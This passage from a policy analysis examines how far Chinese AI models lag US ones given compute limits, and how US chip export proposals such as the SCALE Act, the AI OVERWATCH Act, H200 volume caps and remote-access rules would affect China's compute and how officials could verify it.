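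The actual lag is therefore about half what the national totals suggest under these assumptions. One reason is that a single model uses very little of a country's compute. Epoch AI estimates how much computation individual training runs used, and labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
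| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0×10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9×10²⁴ | 140 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ | 145 |

At 40% utilisation, about 1,200 H100s could perform the training computation for Kimi K2 Thinking in 100 days. Those chips would provide less than a thousandth of the compute in China, so a national shortage need not have limited that run. It could still have limited the earlier experiments, which these figures exclude.

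GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking. By the formula, that gap should put Kimi a year and a half behind, but American models had passed Kimi's score only about seven months earlier. Either methods improve much faster than the example assumes, or Moonshot had other help.

### What made up the difference

Better algorithms clearly account for some of it. DeepSeek-R1 came 22 months after GPT-4 and scored far higher with a fifth of the compute, which implies that methods improved at least 2.5-fold a year, and probably much more. If methods improved tenfold a year, a tenfold compute gap would mean a lag of only eight months.

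American companies can use the same methods, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched R1 with similar compute, though seven months later. Methods that both countries can use shorten a lag but don't remove it. Developers also differ widely in how much compute they use to reach similar scores. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which scored two points higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, took over 100 times as much compute.

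Chips bought before the controls tightened were enough to train models such as Kimi K2 Thinking. Chinese companies legally imported roughly 116,000 H800s, and training Kimi K2 Thinking took the equivalent of about 1% of them running for 100 days. But a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 146,000 H800s, more than all those that entered China legally. The old stock is therefore a better guide to what Chinese companies have trained so far than to what they will be able to train in the next few years.

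Developers also used newer chips outside China. Chris McGuire, interviewed in Froman's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), says the White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. He concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology as it tries to keep up.

The White House also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. This saves compute because the American developer has already done the long search for good answers, and the follower only has to learn from them. McGuire points out that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This is some evidence of distillation, but a model could also pick up the name from text on the internet.

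The practice extends well beyond one company. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using the outputs of American models (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's weak hacking results fit the allegations, but they would also fit a developer that had concentrated on other skills. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits, so a lag in hacking may partly reflect the company's choices.

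Distillation could explain why Chinese models stay close without taking the lead, since a developer can copy only what a rival has already built. But McGuire says distillation replaces only part of the training process, so it can't be the whole explanation. The rest of training still takes compute. Moonshot, for example, says it gave K3.1 Pro substantially more reinforcement learning than K3.

American companies also use much of their compute for work that a comparison of public models doesn't capture, such as serving users and training models they never release. If an American company puts 10% of its research compute into final training, about OpenAI's share in 2024, and a Chinese company puts in 20%, a tenfold gap in research compute becomes a fivefold gap in final training. With G at 6.6, the lag falls from 15 months to 10.

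Some American results are also not public, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company already had internally in February 2026. The commenter estimates that counting it would widen the gap that spring from less than two months to about six. This is one person's estimate, but the gap is wider than public results show whenever American companies hold back their models for longer than Chinese companies do.

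### Signs of shortage

Lennart Heim expected a compute shortage to limit how many models Chinese companies could train and how widely they could deploy them. There is more evidence of these limits than of Chinese AI falling further behind. DeepSeek was short of capacity for months after it launched V4, and prices for Huawei's chips rose sharply.

In November 2026, sources told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If each model takes the same amount of compute, this implies that overseas chips supply at least half of the compute Moonshot uses for development.

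In the earlier example, if a company released a model once a year instead of every six months, its average lag would rise from 5.6 months to 8.6, even if each model were no further behind on release day. Just before each new release, the company would be more than 14 months behind. China's overall lag would grow by less, because other companies would release models in between.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November but missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new limits on overseas chips could push the release back to early 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's flagship model has stalled too.

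Z.ai meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If so, the shortage pushed Z.ai towards efficiency, as Jensen Huang argues it would, but the company still wanted to train the larger model.

These accounts of Moonshot and Z.ai come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast. The rental market offers some independent support. The Business Times also reports that data centres in Asia have begun looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of a B300 has fallen 7% since the end of October. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* gives an even bleaker account of the companies' prospects. McGuire had predicted in the summer that the American lead would grow within a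 year.

### Too few chips or chips that are too weak?

Chinese models show that a country can stay within months of the frontier with a tenth of the leader's compute, at least while it can learn from the leader and use some of the leader's chips. It is harder to tell how much smaller the lag would be with more compute. A lag of several months does not prove a chip shortage. Amazon is not subject to export controls, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier on release, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

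We can learn even less from the record about the effect of chip quality. We can't tell from a model's score whether its compute came from a few strong chips or many weak ones. American rules have also reduced the number and quality of China's chips together. When a Chinese company loses a rented cluster of Blackwells, it loses a large amount of compute and its best chips at once, so either loss could explain a delay in its next model.

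Many of the best-known Chinese models also provide little evidence about Huawei's chips, because their developers used Nvidia's. Even DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips could be due to immature software rather than weak hardware.

The restrictions of late 2026 won't by themselves show how far a shortage of compute has held back Chinese AI, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time. A better test would be for a company such as Moonshot to replace its overseas chips with Ascends of equal total computing power and train a comparable model. If training took much longer, the cause would be the quality of the chips, their network or their software. If training took about as long as before, but few companies could get enough Ascends to do the same, the main problem would be quantity.

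## What each answer implies for export policy

The record of Chinese models doesn't show whether chip quality or quantity matters more, so American lawmakers have proposed rules that fit each answer, and some bills combine several of these rules. Each rule requires officials to establish facts, such as a chip's speed or a country's total compute, and some of these are much easier to check than others.

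### Fixed thresholds

A fixed performance threshold fits the view that chip quality limits a country's AI compute. It blocks chips above a set performance level and allows any number below it, which is safe only if weaker chips cannot do the same work. Weaker chips can often replace stronger ones for running models, and they may be able to replace them for training at a higher cost.

Nvidia got around earlier thresholds by cutting the feature that the rule measured and keeping the others. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which the Republican senator Jim Banks introduced in April with colleagues from both parties, would make this harder. It keeps the 2023 limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and adds three more tests. A data-centre chip would need a licence for China if it met any one of them:

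- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second
- links of at least 1,100 gigabytes per second
- a sum of the two of at least 1,700

The last test covers, for example, a chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,300 and a link bandwidth of 1,000, each just under its separate limit. The H20, with a memory bandwidth of 4,000, would need a licence despite its slow arithmetic.

The Commerce Department would have to refuse every application to export stronger chips, including those with a TPP of 21,000 or more and most with a performance density of at least 21. The H200, with a density of 19.4, would narrowly avoid the ban. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban would start at the much lower 2023 limits, so Nvidia couldn't design a new Blackwell chip for China with a TPP of 20,000.

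Fixed limits become outdated as software and Chinese chips improve. Under the bill, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not change the limits until two years after the government sent Congress a national AI strategy. If Huawei's chips passed the limits in the meantime, the rule would cost American companies sales without denying Chinese buyers much.

### Thresholds that follow Chinese production

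In August 2025, Representative John Moolenaar proposed an export limit that would move with China's chipmaking ability, which he called a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Each year, intelligence agencies would assess the best chip China could make in commercial quantities. BIS would then allow exports of American chips only slightly better than that one, judged by TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth. Chinese companies would keep buying American hardware, but each chip would give them little more computing power than a Chinese one.

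Moolenaar's SCALE Act of April 2026 would set the limit at 110% of the performance of China's best mass-produced chip (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, 2026). A chip counts as mass-produced if China makes enough of it to meet at least a quarter of annual demand in the countries the bill targets. The bill counts only chips made in China, which appears to exclude the Ascend 910Cs with Taiwanese dies. If no chip met the volume test, the Commerce Department would have to deny all exports.

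That could easily happen. DIGITIMES expected Chinese designers to supply 2.12 million high-end chips in 2026. If demand were no higher than that, a chip would need a volume of 530,000 to qualify, and only the Ascend 950PR, at an expected 750,000, would. But Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. Adding the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell to companies with Chinese ties raises demand to 5.5 million and the required volume to about 1.4 million, which no Huawei chip would reach.

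The next table shows what the 110% limit would allow with three different Huawei chips as the benchmark.

| Benchmark | TPP limit | Memory limit, TB/s | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 8,800 | 1.8 | blocked by memory | blocked |
| Ascend 910C | about 13,900 | 3.5 | blocked by memory | blocked |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,800 | 4.4 | allowed | blocked |

The H200 fails in every case, so the SCALE Act is much stricter than the rule of January 2026. It is also stricter than the table suggests, because it keeps that rule's cap, which limits exports of each product to 50% of its American sales. A chip designed to be only 10% better than Huawei's would have few American buyers, so very few could be exported. The H20, which Nvidia made only for China, would have a cap of zero.

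The threshold can rise with Chinese progress but normally cannot fall. When Huawei moved from the 910C to the 950, the TPP of its newest chip dropped by more than a third. A limit based on the 910C would have stayed where it was unless the Commerce Department told Congress in writing that a specific threat required a cut. Chinese officials could also influence the limit somewhat by encouraging Huawei to publicise or hide its production.

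### Volume caps and the H200

A volume cap fits the view that total compute matters most, because it limits sales even of chips that officials consider weak. The cap in force since January 2026 allows a company to sell China up to half as much of a product as it has sold for use in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates how many chips the cap permits.

CNAS starts from Epoch AI's sales data. It estimates that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s by the end of 2025 and that AMD had sold MI325Xs equivalent to another 97,000. About 85% of compute outside China is in the United States, so the cap comes to

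**(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000 H200-equivalents**

CNAS doesn't expect this number to rise much, because American buyers have moved on to newer chips. If officials also allowed the H100 and the other older chips that qualify, the total would be 2.3 million.

An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these numbers can be added directly to China's stock. By ChinaTalk's estimates, that stock is about 2.65 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips. The table shows how each volume would change a US lead of ten to one, assuming all the chips are H200s.

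| Sales to China | H200-equivalents | Rise in China's compute | A 10-to-1 lead becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly what Nvidia sold before it stopped | 50,000 | 2% | 9.8 to 1 |
| The cap, for the H200 and MI325X | 890,000 | 34% | 7.5 to 1 |
| The cap, for all qualifying chips | 2.3 million | 87% | 5.4 to 1 |
| Everything Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | 3.4 million | 128% | 4.4 to 1 |

The ten-to-one ratio and the stock of 2.65 million come from different counts. This doesn't change the proportional effect, because adding a third to China's stock cuts any lead by a quarter. The effect is larger if we count only the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Adding 890,000 would then increase the stock by 49% and reduce a ten-to-one lead to 6.7 to one.

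By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 of these chips, almost exactly the number in CNAS's estimate. Chinese import restrictions then kept most of them out, so the cap was a poor predictor of how many China received. It would become important if the Chinese government eased those restrictions.

#### The same chips, measured by memory

Together, 890,000 H200s have about as much memory bandwidth as 1.3 million H100s. That is slightly more than the combined bandwidth of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

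The sales would raise China's memory bandwidth by a smaller percentage than its arithmetic, however, because China already has so many H20s. If we use ChinaTalk's chip counts and treat the smuggled and rented chips as H100s, China has the bandwidth of roughly 4.5 million H100s. The H200s would add about 28%. If American chips have the H100's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic, as Nvidia's Blackwells roughly do, a ten-to-one American lead in arithmetic is only about six to one in bandwidth, and the sales would cut that to 4.6 to one. The American lead is therefore smaller for a country that mainly wants to run models, both before and after the sales.

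The H200s would also bring roughly 125 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into China, over five times as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei chips with Chinese HBM to contain in 2026.

#### Scarce factory capacity

CNAS thinks exporters cannot credibly certify, as the rule requires, that sales to China won't take factory capacity from American customers. The H200 needs the same manufacturing process and advanced packaging as the better Blackwell chips. TSMC makes both, and its chief executive said its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. The memory maker SK Hynix had sold all its HBM for 2026.

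An H200 has one large logic die and a B300 has two. If TSMC had no spare capacity, making 890,000 H200s would mean giving up about 445,000 B300s, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. Even if all those B300s would have gone to American buyers, losing them would reduce the lead only from 7.5 to about 7.2. Most of the change in the ratio comes from what China gains. But the American companies waiting for chips would lose more computing power than China gained. Selling H200s that Nvidia had already made would avoid that loss.

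A one-time sale also matters less as the United States builds more. CNAS notes that American compute has historically grown about threefold a year. If it tripled again and China added only Huawei's expected output, a ten-to-one American lead would become 22 to one without the H200s and 18 to one with them. CNAS worries more that chipmakers would use the opening to push for Blackwell sales under the same formula.

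CNAS calls the cap a statement of current policy, not a hard constraint, because the government can change the rule or approve sales above the cap at any time.

### Limits on China's total compute

The January rule caps each product separately, while a limit on total compute would cover all of them together. Moolenaar's 2025 letter paired the moving threshold with a rule that China's compute should not exceed 10% of America's, to prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". BIS would add China's own production to the chips sold there and approve or refuse licences based on the total.

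ChinaTalk describes the SCALE Act as a limit on the quality of individual chips, which might suggest that Moolenaar dropped the second part. He didn't. The bill's text includes a limit on total compute, and it is stricter than the one in his letter:

| | 2025 letter | SCALE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Limit, as a share of US compute | 10% | 5% |
| Whose compute counts | China's | that of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and any others the government adds |
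| What counts | Chinese production and chips sold to China | all AI hardware in those countries, plus what their companies own or rent elsewhere |
| How it is measured | total computing power | separately for processing power, links and memory |
| Above the limit | BIS could refuse licences | presumption of denial |

The bill would require the Commerce Department to deny exports of chips above the 110% threshold. If exports broke the 5% limit, the department would only presume that they should be denied, and an exporter could try to overcome that presumption.

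China is already far over both limits, according to the estimates for early 2026. If the chips they rent are counted as theirs, Chinese companies have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents and American buyers have 12.9 million. A limit of five per cent of the American total would be about 650,000, less than a quarter of what China has. If American compute tripled in a year, the limit would rise to 1.9 million, still below China's present stock. After another tripling it would be 5.8 million, which would leave room for exports only if China's compute had no more than about doubled by then.

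For at least the first year or two, the 5% limit would probably block nearly all sales and make the 110% threshold irrelevant. But the presumption applies if a licence "would cause" the total to exceed 5%, and an exporter could argue that one more shipment would not cause this because China passed the limit years ago.

A better Huawei chip raises the threshold, which loosens that limit, but additional Huawei chips count toward the total and leave less room for American sales. The 5% limit on the total would therefore leave American companies the least room to sell when Huawei was making the most chips, even though the bill's stated policy includes using American hardware to crowd Chinese designers out of their home market.

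### Memory and chipmaking tools

Controls on memory and chipmaking tools limit both the number and the quality of the chips China can make. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably Huawei's scarcest component, so these controls are well targeted for now. They reduce domestic supply, so they matter most when China can import few finished chips.

The main weakness of the 2024 rule on HBM was its timing. In the month before companies had to comply, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China, enough for 700,000 910Cs after packaging losses. If the rule had taken effect immediately, it would have kept out more computing power than many forecasts had Huawei producing in a year. Distributors also allegedly got around the rule by attaching HBM to chips that did not work.

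Tool controls work more slowly, because factories keep the machines they already have. They also depend on other governments, since Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the key tools. The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict more of their sales. Representative Michael Baumgartner said it would keep the most advanced machines out of China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). In the same article, Chris McGuire said that negotiators had softened the bill, but that it would still stop exporters from using American technology in several critical tools they can now sell to China.

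Much of the cost would fall on foreign toolmakers such as Besi, which depend heavily on Chinese customers. In July 2026, the Chinese government denounced the proposed restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Limits on remote use

A rule about where chips are installed does not cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates these at just over 1 million H100-equivalents. If the remote-access rule of November 2026 ended all this rental, it would remove slightly more compute than the January rule would add if H200 exports reached the full cap.

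Some renting by Chinese companies will probably continue. A company can split its rentals among many small sites, or rent through an intermediary that the operator doesn't recognise as Chinese. The SCALE Act would treat a company as Chinese if Chinese owners held more than 10% of it, but an operator would still have to find out who the owners were.

Moolenaar's letter was more permissive and would let Chinese customers rent chips of the same quality they could buy. American cloud companies would check who their customers were, log every job, and refuse military users and Chinese users attempting frontier training runs. This would keep the revenue in the United States. It would also let the operator see what the chips were doing and cut off access, neither of which is possible once a chip has been sold to a company in China.

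A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced it in June 2026 (IANS, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). Providers would have little commercial reason to report a good customer. A mandatory limit costs them more, because they lose those customers.

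### Freer sales

People who think China will make up for weak chips anyway see little benefit in any of these limits. They would allow more sales, to keep developers on American software and fund the next generation of chips. Looser rules would also have the advantage of giving smugglers less to profit from.

Freer sales would be hard to reverse, because the United States can tighten a licence rule later but cannot take back chips already in China. They would also leave Chinese officials to decide how many chips their country received. CNAS points out that these officials have controlled imports of the H200 through informal guidance instead of a published ban, which leaves them free to cut off American sellers once China no longer needs them.

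### Three bills in the defence bill

On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts. The House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. The SCALE Act is not among the three measures.

Congress has attached chip controls to this bill before. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed the GAIN AI Act from it, as The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) recounts. The new measures had been in preparation for months, and WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Banks had added his to the Senate's version. Support grew after lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang in early December about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. (Nvidia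 had reinstated Huang as chief executive in November, 11 days after he resigned.)

A Brookings Institution researcher told Marketplace that President Trump would find it hard to veto a bill that funds the armed forces. Before the text came out, the head of an advocacy group said there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass (Marketplace, *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?*, 2026).

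The version of the **AI OVERWATCH Act** in the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Existing rules already set a presumption against such sales, so the main change is that the administration could no longer allow them. The ban would last until about the middle of 2028. The first Blackwells shipped in late 2024, so by then they would be near the end of the roughly four years for which developers have used past generations to train frontier models.

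The defence bill would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the act, explains that the House version copies the procedure for arms sales. The Commerce Department would send each proposed licence to Congress, which could block it within 30 days by enacting a joint resolution. A president can veto such a resolution, so lawmakers would usually need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted. The delay and publicity from this review might matter more than the power to block a sale.

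The Senate version, as Banks introduced it, would have required BIS to consider China's total compute, but set no numerical limit on it. For every licence, the bureau would have had to certify that the sale would not harm the American advantage in "total nationally installed processing power capacity", and to give Congress the number of chips and the analysis behind the certification.

Lawfare describes an unusual division over the act. A Republican committee chairman led the push for it and national-security experts praised it, but the White House's AI adviser criticised it.

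To curb smuggling, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported AI chips include a way to verify their location. A House committee later approved a revised text by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The defence bill requires businesses to track their chips.

**MATCH Act.** The softened version remains in the bill. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the Commerce Department would also have to require licences for remote access to AI chips. That would put into law a control that now exists only as a regulation.

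### What officials can verify

The instruments differ as much in what officials have to know as in what they limit.

| What officials have to know | Main evidence | How wrong it could be | Which rules need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip's specifications | laboratory tests of samples | very little, once the rule fixes the number format | thresholds |
| Chips sold | sales and customs records | about 100,000 chips for the H200 cap | volume caps |
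| A chip's location | signals from the chip | from a few hundred kilometres to no answer at all | limits on users and resale |
| A country's total compute | company filings, satellite images, intelligence | 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents for China | limits on total compute |

Specifications are the easiest to measure, because every unit of a chip model has the same design and a laboratory needs to test only a few samples. A threshold tied to Huawei's best chip would also require officials to know how many China makes, and their estimate for 2025 was a quarter of Epoch AI's.

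A shipment count is a reliable measure of the exporter's first sale. It is less reliable for calculating the H200 cap, which depends on how many chips American customers bought for use in the United States, because Nvidia knows who bought its chips but not always where the buyers installed them. CNAS assumes these purchases make up 85% of sales. If the share were 75%, as the Institute for Progress assumes for new chips, the cap would be about 790,000 chips instead of 890,000.

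The count also doesn't show who uses the chips after delivery. CNAS calls it unrealistic to expect a Chinese buyer such as Alibaba to screen and report its customers against the wishes of the Chinese government, whose laws require companies to assist the security services. It also cites a study of organisations that had won several AI-related contracts from the Chinese military. The study found that nearly three quarters of them were civilian firms with no declared state ownership.

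Location checks could catch some resale. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server were in Singapore, such a reply would prove that the chip was not in mainland China. A slow reply would not prove that the chip had been moved, because an ordinary network delay could cause it. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, but the lack of a reply would give officials a reason to inspect the data centre where the chip was supposed to be.

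Nvidia has reportedly developed technology that could support such checks, and CNAS considers them a partial remedy. But the checks would not reveal who was using a chip over the internet. A chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company rented it full-time.

A national total is the hardest figure to establish because it is subject to all the other uncertainties, plus those from smuggling and secret production. It is also easy to confuse with annual production. Moolenaar's letter compares Huawei's expected output of 200,000 chips in 2025 with the "around 14 million" it says American companies were deploying that year. But 14 million is close to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' projection of the entire American stock, so the letter probably compares one year's production with chips accumulated over several.

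The estimated range for China's total compute is 3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than three times what the full H200 cap would add. Officials could still apply the SCALE Act's 5% limit today, because even the low end, 1.8 million, is far above the 650,000 the limit allows. They would need a much better estimate once American compute grew enough to bring China's share near 5%, because a small error could determine whether Nvidia was allowed to sell hundreds of thousands of chips.
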